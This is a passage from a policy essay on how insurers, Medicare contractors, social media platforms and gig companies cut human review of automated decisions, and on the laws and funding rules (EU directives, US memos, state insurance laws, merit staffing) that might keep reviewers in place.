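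Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings with correct diagnosis codes, and that the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment. The same list could well speed up some payments and lead to bulk refusals of others. Muney argued that examining every refusal by hand would require many more doctors, and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. This argument is reasonable when a test has no medical use, but a list of approved diagnoses can't always identify such tests.

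Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test medically unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although a patient could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test, but few people would pursue $350 for that long.

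Cigna's reviewers also faced time pressure on more expensive cases. Dashboards from early 2022 list a handling time of four minutes for an advance approval and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision, according to ProPublica reporting republished by PNHP, an American doctors' campaign group. Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues writing that they couldn't do the work well in four minutes.

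In July 2023 Cigna members sued the insurer in California, alleging that it had broken a state law requiring individual review of claims. Cigna defended its PxDx review as standard and similar to other insurers' processes, according to Healthcare Dive. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue.

### UnitedHealth's predicted stays

UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit after leaving hospital. The insurer acquired the tool when it bought naviHealth in 2020, and has used it in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, an investigation by the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected.

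On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, a nurse who thought someone needed another week could not have met it. If they applied it to the average across many patients, nurses would have had more room for judgement. Either way, the target would have encouraged staff to agree with the prediction.

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the tool to override physicians' decisions and wrongly deny care. Their complaint also alleges that patients won more than 90% of appeals but only about 0.2% of members appealed. If so, the insurer would have kept its saving in at least 998 of every 1,000 refusals. As with the HealthCare.gov appeals, we can't assume that the people who didn't appeal would have won at the same rate.

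UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum calls the tool a guide to the help a patient may need. The spokesperson says coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and that the lawsuit "has no merit". Even if that is the formal process, a guide can still determine the result if staff have to meet a target based on it.

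The case has not yet been decided on the facts. In February 2025 the judge let only some of the claims proceed, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents in March 2026. An *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until September to submit expert evidence for a class action. The plaintiffs had not yet moved to certify a class when they filed their *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) in August.

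In that filing, the plaintiffs argue that members' premiums paid for claims review as well as insurance, and that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of the review it had promised. If a court accepts this, members could claim for the missing review without each having to prove that a refusal was medically wrong. UnitedHealth would then owe money for removing review even where the software was right.

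### Medicare contractors who earn money from refusals

Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, used to require advance approval for very few treatments. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR in six states, covering treatments it considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, assigned a private technology company to each state. Doctors can ask the company for approval first, or treat the patient and have the company check the claim before Medicare pays.

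Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a contractor earns 25% of the average Medicare spending that each refusal is assumed to avert, provided the refusal stands. CMS first reduces that spending figure by the share of claims that Medicare already refused before the pilot. For a $1,000 treatment with a 10% reduction, the contractor earns $225 by refusing and nothing by approving. A poor quality score cuts the payment by 5% or 10%, so a contractor with the worst score would still get $202.50.

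Before the company refuses a request, a licensed clinician must review it and confirm that it fails Medicare's criteria. But the guide sets no minimum time for the review, and the company pays the clinician. If a doctor who costs $120 an hour spends 15 minutes on a request and approves it, the company has spent $30 and given up $225.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the safeguards against unjustified refusals. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician. The company reviewing the request gets only one payment per patient for a given treatment, and loses it if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. CMS argues that these payment rules encourage companies to decide correctly the first time, because they also bear the cost of every resubmission. CMS also audits the companies' decisions and can end a contract for poor performance.

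The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that an appeal is available only if the provider performs the treatment and submits a claim. If a doctor cancels the treatment after a refusal, there is nothing to appeal, and the contractor keeps its fee. DLA Piper also notes that earlier Medicare audits, whose contractors worked for contingency fees, led to denials and a large backlog of appeals.

Some clinicians seem to overrule the software. In Texas, contractors initially approved 62% of requests, and 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post article cited by Healthcare Dive. If these figures are comparable, people approved more than half of the requests that had failed at first, even though their employer could lose a fee for each approval. Some doctors may have sent extra records in the meantime, but the gap suggests that cutting or rushing this team could affect many patients.

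Other contractors looked worse. Two of them refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one, Virtix, refused more than it approved, according to CMS records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained through a lawsuit. One request in the records waited 83 days for an answer. A shortage of capacity doesn't have to lead to refusals, though. Another contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and said it would approve every request automatically until it was.

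Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six contractors between January and March. One contractor had left 459 cases without a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. It took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes. The letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

Patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer of the targeted injections than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap narrowed after three months. Hannah Neprash, the lead author, said the researchers couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, but CMS is already paying the contractors for refusals.

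The pilot was still running at the start of December 2026. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against considering a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on federal money for the pilot, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that left the pilot in place expires on 11 December.

### Fewer moderators

When a social media company wrongly removes a post, it saves the wages of the moderator who might have prevented or corrected the mistake, whereas an insurer that wrongly denies a claim keeps the payment. Social media users usually pay nothing for the service and have little leverage, but a shop that sells through Instagram can lose its income if it loses its account.

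In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram and rely less on outside contractors. Meta said, as quoted by RTÉ, that software is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to scams that keep changing. The Ukrainian business report *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* (Економічна правда) describes the move as part of a wider effort to offset Meta's enormous spending on AI, which is also a plausible motive.

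Meta decided to cut about 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its workforce. A week later, its contractor Covalen began consultations on up to 720 redundancies in Dublin, the second major round in six months, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Covalen layoffs hit hundreds as Meta shifts to AI moderation*. Not all of the 8,000 jobs were reviewer jobs, so the two numbers can't be added to count lost moderators.

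AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The Financial Times had reported a goal of automating more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). Despite Hutchinson's headline, that goal doesn't necessarily mean dismissing 90% of the reviewers.

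In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the company was moderating with "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees also said the AI misses nuance, especially outside English, and removes posts it shouldn't, and that users find it harder than before to get such mistakes corrected. These accounts are the impressions of a few insiders and include no error rates.

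Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations. Meta also said users can appeal. The test results are serious evidence against the claim that automation makes first decisions worse. But accuracy could still have fallen in smaller languages, and the results cover only one stage of the process.

Suppose human moderators wrongly remove 100 posts and appeals restore half of them, so 50 wrongful removals stand. Software that makes 13% fewer errors would wrongly remove 87. If the appeals team has shrunk and now restores only 30% of those, 61 stand, and users are worse off despite the better software. Appeals would have to restore at least 43% for fewer than 50 to stand. Meta could settle whether users are better off by publishing, for each language, how many people appeal, how many win and how long they wait.

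Meta plans to keep people making the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI*. Concentrating scarce staff there makes sense because losing an account usually matters more than losing a post. But this review still depends on having enough staff to read the appeals.

TikTok has been making similar cuts for longer. In October 2024 it cut about 500 jobs in Malaysia, most of them in content moderation, and planned large cuts in the UK. In 2025 it put several hundred more UK jobs at risk, weeks after laying off 150 moderators in Berlin, according to Influencer Marketing Hub's *TikTok AI Shift Puts UK Content Moderation Staff at Risk*. In November 2026 it was still replacing moderators with AI, and dismissed workers were fighting back, as Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*.

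According to The Express Tribune, TikTok says automated technology takes down over 85% of the content it removes for breaking its rules, and that AI spares moderators some distressing material. That share would rise if the software became better at finding violations, but also if it removed more posts by mistake.

Automating content moderation spares people from watching violent and abusive material, which can traumatise them. But RMIT University's *The Repost* (2026) points out that AI models learn from moderators' decisions. A platform that keeps too few moderators will have fewer recent human decisions to use in finding the software's mistakes.

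### Suspended drivers and couriers

Ride-hailing and delivery companies use software to look for fraud, failed identity checks and low ratings, and some suspend accounts automatically. A suspended worker usually objects through the app or a support line. Meaningful review depends on who reads the objection. Even if a company employs thousands of support agents, they can't correct a wrongful suspension if they can see only the alert and send only a standard reply.

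A delivery platform has little financial reason to review a courier's suspension quickly. Suppose a courier earns €450 a week in delivery fees and the platform keeps another €150. If the platform wrongly suspends the courier for three weeks, the courier loses €1,350, but the platform loses almost nothing because other couriers can deliver most of the same orders. An hour-long interview costing €50 would save the courier far more than that, but for the platform it is mostly an expense. When couriers are scarce, a platform may answer objections faster for that reason alone.

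Penalties can also change whether a company thinks review is worth its cost. Uber formally had human reviewers, but the Amsterdam court found their work little more than symbolic. The Dutch regulator later fined Uber €824,990,000, enough to pay for about 16.5 million interviews at €50 each. A company setting its support budget will give less weight to a fine that may arrive years later or shrink on appeal, but one this large could still make interviews look cheap.

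### Cuts without a vote

When the Australian government stopped aged-care assessors from changing an algorithm's result, senators could question the officials responsible. Company managers can restrict review without a vote by raising a reviewer's daily target or dropping a phone interview, and customers may see no change in the wording of their letters.

Companies also rarely disclose such changes. PxDx had been in use for more than a decade before ProPublica obtained internal records. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case needed a court order to get documents. The letters to WISeR's contractors became public because a government agency wrote them, and freedom of information law doesn't normally cover letters between two private companies. Redundancy consultations like Covalen's show how many jobs are at risk, but not how many of those jobs involved handling appeals.

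Outsourcing makes the loss even harder to see. When TikTok cut UK jobs in 2025, it planned to move the work to other European offices and outside providers, so a person might still review each post but with less time or training. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024) cites the Bureau's earlier findings on outsourced TikTok moderators, who described demanding or impossible targets, pay deductions and extensive surveillance. Deductions for missing a target discourage moderators from spending longer on a difficult case. Some moderators in Colombia earned as little as £235 a month in 2022, against about £2,000 in the UK, though low pay doesn't make someone a bad reviewer.

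When a platform pays a contractor per decision, a lower price can leave reviewers less time for each case. Suppose the platform pays $1 per decision and a reviewer costs the contractor $12 an hour. The reviewer has to finish 12 cases an hour to cover that cost, which leaves five minutes for each. If the platform negotiates the price down to 75 cents, the reviewer has to finish 16 cases an hour, which leaves three minutes and 45 seconds for each. The platform has cut its review budget by a quarter without dismissing anyone, and it can still truthfully tell its users that a person looks at every case.

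## Legal duties that a budget cut would breach

A platform that cuts the price it pays per decision can still truthfully say that a person looks at every case, so a law that requires only a person won't stop the cut. The law would have to address the number of reviewers, the time they have, or what happens to the customer when no reviewer is free, and very few laws do. The table shows whether a cut from ten reviewers to seven, with the same caseload, would likely breach each of eight rules, ordered roughly from the easiest to escape to the hardest.

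| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does the cut breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| US memo M-25-21 | In force | Unlikely, and the agency can grant itself a waiver |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In force | No, if a person still makes the high-impact decisions |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 20(6) and 42 | In force | No, but the largest platforms must publish the lower number |
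| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 10(2) | Adopted; four of 27 states met the deadline | Arguably, if seven are no longer "sufficient" |
| State laws on insurers' denials | In force in California and several other states | Only if doctors stop considering each patient |
| US merit staffing | In force | Only if software or contractors take over the decisions |
| New York's LOADinG Act | In force | Yes if AI caused the job losses, no if the budget did |
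| Continued payment during review | In force for some US benefits | No, but delay becomes expensive |

### Rules that a budget office enforces

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued M-25-21, a memorandum to US federal agencies that covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Agencies must train the people who oversee such a system, maintain human oversight and, where appropriate, offer those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

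An agency's own chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system. One permitted reason is that compliance would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency that has already dismissed its reviewers can use this reason by saying that reviewing every case would halt its work. The Agriculture Department official who called human involvement untenable made much the same argument about IT security.

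An agency that issues a waiver has to give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. It can avoid these steps by deciding that its software isn't the principal basis for the decision, on the grounds that an employee signs the result.

The memo is also easy to replace, because doing so doesn't require a vote in Congress. The draft that Stanford RegLab criticised for requiring too much review became M-24-10 in March 2024. M-24-10 told agencies to notify people of adverse decisions and, in many cases, to let them opt out of AI in favour of a person. About a year later, M-25-21 replaced it and dropped both duties.

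Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has bound most federal departments since 2020, requires more human involvement when a decision could do more harm. Before launching a system, a department answers a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. Departments may fully automate decisions at levels I and II, where the effects are modest and probably reversible, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

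This is a sensible way to use scarce reviewers, but departments score themselves. Suppose a system scores 58% for risk. That puts it in level III, which starts just above 50% and requires a person to make the decision. If the department also earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions, the scoring rules take 15% off the risk score, and the system drops to level II. One of those precautions is a process for staff to override the system, so promising one can help a department avoid the duty to have a person decide. The department has to update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change, but dismissing the staff who handle overrides changes neither.

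Neither document gives a claimant a right to sue over the lack of a human reviewer, and no independent regulator checks compliance. OMB and the Treasury Board of Canada are responsible for enforcement but also oversee government spending, so they may be reluctant to penalise a department for a saving they asked it to make.

### Qualified staff, and a public count of them

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest online platforms since 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Article 20 requires platforms, except those run by small companies, to let users complain free of charge when the platform removes their post or suspends their account. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

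The word "supervision" weakens Article 20(6). If one qualified person supervised software that decides thousands of complaints a day and opened only a few of them, the platform could argue that it had complied. The ICO's draft guidance in the UK rejects such spot checks for significant decisions, but Article 20(6) doesn't mention them.

Article 42 makes a cut harder to hide. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish a report every six months on the people they assign to content moderation, broken down by official EU language. It must also cover the staff who handle complaints and their qualifications, training and support. Other articles require platforms to publish how many complaints they received, how long they took to decide them and how many decisions they reversed.

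An outsider can use these numbers to estimate the most time that moderators could spend on each complaint. Suppose a platform decides 60,000 complaints in one language in six months and reports 40 moderators for that language, each with 700 hours of casework. They have at most 28 minutes per complaint, and less in practice, because they also review posts that nobody has complained about. If the next report shows ten moderators and the same number of complaints, the limit falls to seven minutes. This would be a better way to check for the "skeleton teams" that Meta's employees described than relying on their impressions or the company's average accuracy. However, Article 42 doesn't clearly require a separate count of the moderators who handle complaints, so a platform could move people from appeals to first decisions without changing the published total.

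The European Commission supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Meta's appeals process broke the Act because users couldn't explain their side or submit evidence. That finding concerned the information reviewers receive. The Act sets no minimum number of reviewers, and a platform that truthfully reports having two Maltese-speaking moderators has met its disclosure duty.

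### A duty to have enough people

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers companies that organise work through an app, such as Uber and Deliveroo. Article 10(2) requires platforms to have "sufficient human resources for the effective oversight and evaluation" of how automated decisions affect individual workers. The people doing this job must have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise punish them for doing it. By comparison, Article 26 of the AI Act, which doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, requires only "necessary support".

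The directive sets no ratio of staff to cases, so any dispute will begin with what "sufficient" means. Article 10 covers the staff who oversee the system and evaluate its effects at least every two years. Article 11 covers the contact person to whom a suspended courier explains what happened. That person must also have competence, training and authority, but Article 11 doesn't specify how many such people a platform needs or whether it can dismiss them. A platform could therefore keep a well-staffed oversight unit and halve the team that talks to couriers. A court might read Article 10(2) broadly enough to prevent this, since it mentions overriding individual decisions, but the text is unclear on this point.

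The protection from dismissal is also limited, because it forbids only retaliation. A company short of money will say that it is making ordinary redundancies, and the real motive may be hard to prove, as with the members removed from the US Board of Immigration Appeals.

Articles 10(5) and 11 are more specific:

- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.
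- The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.
- If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks.
- If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of having made it, or pay compensation if it can't be corrected.

The two-week limit indirectly sets a minimum staffing level. Suppose a platform receives 600 requests every two weeks and a proper review takes an hour. If each reviewer has 60 hours for casework in that time, the platform needs ten reviewers. With six, it must either miss the deadline in 240 cases or cut each review to 36 minutes. A regulator can easily count missed deadlines, so the platform has good reason to shorten the reviews. The requirement for a substantiated reply discourages this, but only if someone reads the replies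 and notices that they have become identical.

The worker also stays suspended and unpaid in the meantime. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. The survey relies on workers' own accounts and comes from outside the EU, but it suggests that wrongful suspension is fairly common.

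Data protection authorities enforce Articles 10 and 11 where personal data are involved, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unions can bring cases on workers' behalf, and courts can order a platform to hand over evidence, which could include its staffing records. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before they substantially change their automated systems. Dismissing reviewers without changing the software wouldn't trigger that duty, although general redundancy law may require consultation.

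Enforcement may also come too late to influence next year's budget. In 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber under the older GDPR for incidents that, according to the European Data Protection Board, took place between 2018 and 2022.

A delivery platform can also try to avoid these duties through subcontracting. If a small fleet company hires the courier, the courier has no contract with the business whose software suspended the account. In *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for European trade unions, Wray (2026) argues that the company running the algorithm should still conduct the human review. The directive requires equal protection for these workers, but each state must decide how to provide it. In Germany, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. In *Employees without Employers*,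 Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support such a ban on subcontracted labour.

### Four countries on time

An EU directive sets out what national laws must achieve. Until a country passes its own law, a worker generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three the day before, without Lithuania. ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas* reports that the Lithuanian parliament approved its changes that afternoon, but they take effect only in January, according to 15min's *Nuo sausio*.

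Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. Late governments risk fines from the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million for implementing a directive on whistleblowers late. That sum is modest for a large government and doesn't go to the workers. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions also fear some countries will weaken their existing labour laws. Under its own terms, the directive is not a valid reason to weaken them.

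Even a law adopted on time may change little. Estonia's law requires platforms to explain how automated decisions affect workers and gives workers more ways to contest them, according to Деловые ведомости's *Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026). The same newspaper had reported in August that the ride-hailing company Bolt and the delivery company Wolt expected no serious changes. They may already have had enough reviewers, or they may expect that nobody will check how many they have.

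### Denials that only a doctor can make

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software used by a health insurer may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The Department of Managed Health Care and the Department of Insurance enforce the law against the companies they regulate.

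Several other states passed similar laws in 2025, and their wording affects how far an insurer could cut human review to save money. Under Nebraska's law, an algorithm may not be the sole basis for a denial on medical grounds, so a brief human confirmation might be enough to comply. Texas forbids an automated system to make such a denial "wholly or partly", so a brief confirmation is less likely to suffice there. Texas also lets the state insurance department inspect the system. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement.

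None of these laws sets a minimum time for the doctor's review. SB 1120 makes reviews like Cigna's harder to defend, because nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. But it would be harder to challenge a doctor who spends 90 seconds glancing at a summary that the software wrote.

SB 1120 still lets software reject a claim for a missing form or an excluded service without a doctor's review, so an insurer can also avoid that review by reclassifying a refusal. Few denials on HealthCare.gov concern medical necessity in the first place. Federal law also exempts employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves from most state insurance rules, and well over half of Americans with coverage through an employer are in such plans. The state law may not protect these patients, even if their insurance card has Cigna's name on it.

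### Decisions reserved for civil servants

Merit staffing is a US rule that requires civil servants hired on merit to make certain public-benefit decisions. Congress introduced it to stop political patronage, long before computers could decide claims. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, trace it to the early years of unemployment insurance. The Social Security Act of 1935 left states free to hire whomever they liked. Reports soon followed of payments arriving weeks late and jobs going to the politically connected. In 1939 President Roosevelt complained to Congress of "incompetent and politically dominated personnel" in some states, and Congress required merit-based hiring later that year. Food stamps, now called SNAP, got a similar rule in 1977.

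The rule would seem to prevent a state from replacing its reviewers with software. A January 2021 letter from the US Department of Labor lists the unemployment insurance tasks reserved for merit staff, which include advising claimants on eligibility, analysing the facts needed for a decision, making the decision, and directly supervising anyone who does this work. Under the letter, merit staff must also make every finding of overpayment or fraud, and automated systems may not. That instruction would have barred Michigan's MiDAS from making fraud findings by itself.

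A 2012 handbook from the same department, however, acknowledges that some states let software decide certain issues, such as whether a claimant is looking for work, from the claimant's answers alone. The handbook accepts this if the facts "lead to only one conclusion" and otherwise requires an adjudicator to intervene. But the software has to determine whether the facts are that clear, and MiDAS treated a gap between two wage records as if it led to only one conclusion.

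In SNAP, only merit staff may interview applicants or certify them as eligible, but the rules on who may do other tasks have changed several times. In 2010 the federal Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees SNAP, also reserved any task involving contact with clients for merit staff. It then let call-centre contractors give out case information from 2017, and screen people for eligibility and answer their questions from 2020, with its approval. A study for the service concluded that software may "stage the case" for a worker, who must make the final decision. According to the study's summary, the worker still has as many tasks as before but may spend less time on each.

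A state short of money can therefore comply and still weaken review. It can have software prepare the whole case, leave a civil servant to approve it, and cut posts to match the time saved. SNAP rules do require states to report a substantial shift of work from merit staff to automation. Ho and colleagues point out that this is only a duty to report, and it generally doesn't cover changes that affect less than 5% of applicants and recipients. Merit staffing rules also don't set the number of civil servants a state should employ, so a state that dismisses half of them still complies if the rest make every decision.

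The federal departments can withhold the grants that pay for a state's administration, but they have reason to hesitate because this would leave even less money for reviewers.

Ho and colleagues object that merit staffing has also blocked useful modernisation. During the pandemic, some unemployment agencies received up to 33 times their normal number of claims. One state estimated that it needed at least three times its staff, but staffing rose by only 42% between 2020 and 2021. For much of 2020, over a third of applicants waited more than a month for their first payment. States could not train thousands of civil servants in a few weeks and were unsure what the guidance allowed software to do. To meet the deadlines, many experimented with AI despite the legal uncertainty, often with little testing.

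This is a strong argument against the ambiguity, but a weaker one against reserving decisions for people. Ho and colleagues also describe other causes of the delays, including computer systems from the 1970s, bad procurement and irregular technology funding. An agency could have replaced those systems without letting software decide any claims. But merit staffing doesn't guarantee good decisions. In 2023, nearly half of SNAP denials were wrong or came without adequate notice, even though the rule already applied. Ho and colleagues want agencies to evaluate both people and software instead of assuming that either is reliable.

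### A bar on replacing staff with AI

New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, protects state employees' jobs. It bars state agencies from using AI in ways that discharge or displace employees, including through a partial loss of hours or pay, or that transfer their existing duties to an AI system. The original text also required meaningful human review of systems that affect people's benefits or rights. Amendments in early 2025 largely refocused the Act on a public inventory of AI systems and on tools used in employment decisions, but kept the protection for staff.

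This protection is stronger than merit staffing in one respect, because an agency can't dismiss half of its reviewers and give their cases to a machine, even if a civil servant still signs the result. Enforcement falls mainly to public-sector unions, through grievances or in court, and they are more likely than scattered claimants to notice that posts have disappeared.

Proving why reviewers' jobs disappeared is difficult. The Act forbids job losses that result from AI, and an agency with a deficit can say that its reviewers left because of the deficit. It could stop replacing people who retire, let a backlog build up, and buy software a year later to deal with it, without anyone losing a job to AI. The ban on transferring duties might still apply, but the agency would argue that vacant posts have no duties to transfer. Contractors' employees may also fall outside the protection, which matters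 where an agency has outsourced its call centre.

A bar on displacement can also preserve the wrong jobs. If better case files would let seven reviewers do the work of ten, claimants would gain from moving the other three to answering phones. The Act may allow this if nobody loses pay or hours, but a cautious agency might not buy the software. The reviewers it keeps may also still lack the authority to change a result, which is the problem Australia's override bill was meant to solve.

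### Making delay expensive

In both SNAP and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, recipients who request a hearing in time can generally keep their existing benefits until the decision. This default rule follows the reasoning of *Goldberg v. Kelly* and applies whether an official or a computer found the recipient ineligible. Recipients who lose may have to repay the benefits they received while waiting.

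The rule can make a cut cost more than it saves. Suppose 2,000 people a year request a hearing over a benefit of $400 a month. The agency dismisses three reviewers, saves $285,000 a year, and takes a month longer to decide each case. If payments stop at once, the extra month costs the agency nothing. If they continue, the agency pays out another $800,000. If reviewers then confirm 60% of the terminations, $480,000 of that went to people who weren't entitled to it. If the agency recovers a quarter of the $480,000, it loses $360,000, which is $75,000 more than it saved by dismissing the reviewers.

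This works only if the body that employs the reviewers also pays for the delay. In SNAP, the federal government has paid for the benefits, while states share the administrative costs. A state that is slow to hold hearings has therefore saved its own money while spending mostly federal funds.

Private companies can face similar defaults. In Michigan, a request for advance approval of treatment counts as granted if the insurer misses the deadline to answer, so an insurer there can't save money by leaving requests in a queue. In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, a missed deadline legally counts as a refusal, which the patient can appeal. If the plan then misses the deadline for deciding the appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer. This helps patients who persist, but the insurer keeps its money in the meantime.

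A default protects people without anyone having to prove how many reviewers are enough, and a missed deadline is much easier to prove than a careless review. But Justice Black's objection in *Goldberg*, that governments would pay money they didn't owe, applies to every month of delay. Fear of having to repay the money can also deter people from claiming the protection. A rule that continues existing payments doesn't help new applicants. Automatic approval would also be dangerous for some decisions. A platform shouldn't have to reactivate a driver whom a passenger has accused of assault just because its review team is two days late, though it could pay the driver's average earnings until it decides.

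A default of continued payment also does not improve the quality of the review. An agency can stop paying soonest by confirming its own decision, which an overworked reviewer can do in a minute. Continued payment is therefore safest when combined with a duty to give a precise and substantiated reply, like the one in the Platform Work Directive, so that confirming a decision takes nearly as much work as correcting it.

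## Funding rules that keep reviewers paid

Laws like the Platform Work Directive require substantiated replies, which someone has to write. If a deployer stops paying enough people to write them, its cheapest way to comply is to put a name under a standard paragraph, so requiring replies without funding reviewers encourages nominal review.

In other fields, legislators have often tied funding to a duty, with mixed results. In the table, "borrowed" means the rule comes from another field and would need to be adapted to the review of automated decisions.

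| Device | Precedent | Link to automated decisions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding that follows caseload | US unemployment insurance grants | Pays staff who decide claims, but predates automation | Fixed costs remain when cases fall |
| Matching funds | US food aid (SNAP) | Pays staff who decide claims, but predates automation | The funder can lower its share |
| Maintenance of effort | US special education | Borrowed | Exceptions for departing staff and bad years |
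| Trigger clause | US drug-review fees | Borrowed | Too drastic to enforce |
| Protected fee income | US patent office | Borrowed | Money can sit unspent |
| Case fee paid by the deployer | Medical review, UK Financial Ombudsman, EU Digital Services Act | Already in use | Few people take a case outside |
| Reviewer budget before purchase | Whole-life costing of public projects | Close to Green's proposal that agencies prove oversight works first | Later managers can cut it |
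| Fixed share of savings | Percent-for-art rules | Borrowed | Shrinks when savings disappoint |

### Money that follows the caseload

American states run unemployment insurance, but the federal government pays most of the administrative cost from a payroll tax on employers. The Congressional Research Service's *Funding the State Administration of Unemployment Compensation (UC) Benefits* (2024) describes how this funding depends on the number of claims. Each state gets a base grant at the start of the year, and the Labor Department usually reserves some money for states whose workload rises. If weekly claims across the country pass a threshold, more money becomes available without a new vote in Congress.

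In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the U.S. Department of Labor put that threshold at 3,075,000 weekly claims and the extra money at $28.6 million for every 100,000 claims above it. If a recession raised claims to 3,575,000 a week, the extra money would come to $143 million.

A legislature could fund human review the same way, with a set amount for every automated refusal. Under Robodebt, the caseload grew about fifty-fold, so the review budget would have had to grow as much. Much of the government's expected saving would have disappeared before it sent the first letter.

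The American grants also show how such a formula can fall short. The U.S. Department of Labor calculated the states' 2026 base grants for 1.8 million weekly claims, far below the threshold in the 2027 request. When claims fall between those levels, states rely on the money held back. If that money runs out, Congress has to approve more, or the states have to cut their spending or find the money themselves.

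The *Unemployment Insurance Administrative Costs Study*, which outside researchers conducted for the U.S. Department of Labor, compares federal funding with states' costs from 2002 to 2023. Funding tended to exceed costs during recessions and often fell short by 0.5% to 3.6% in the years between. The shortfalls may be larger than they look because the accounts record only what states spent. If a state can't afford a reviewer and leaves the post empty, its costs fall and the funding appears adequate.

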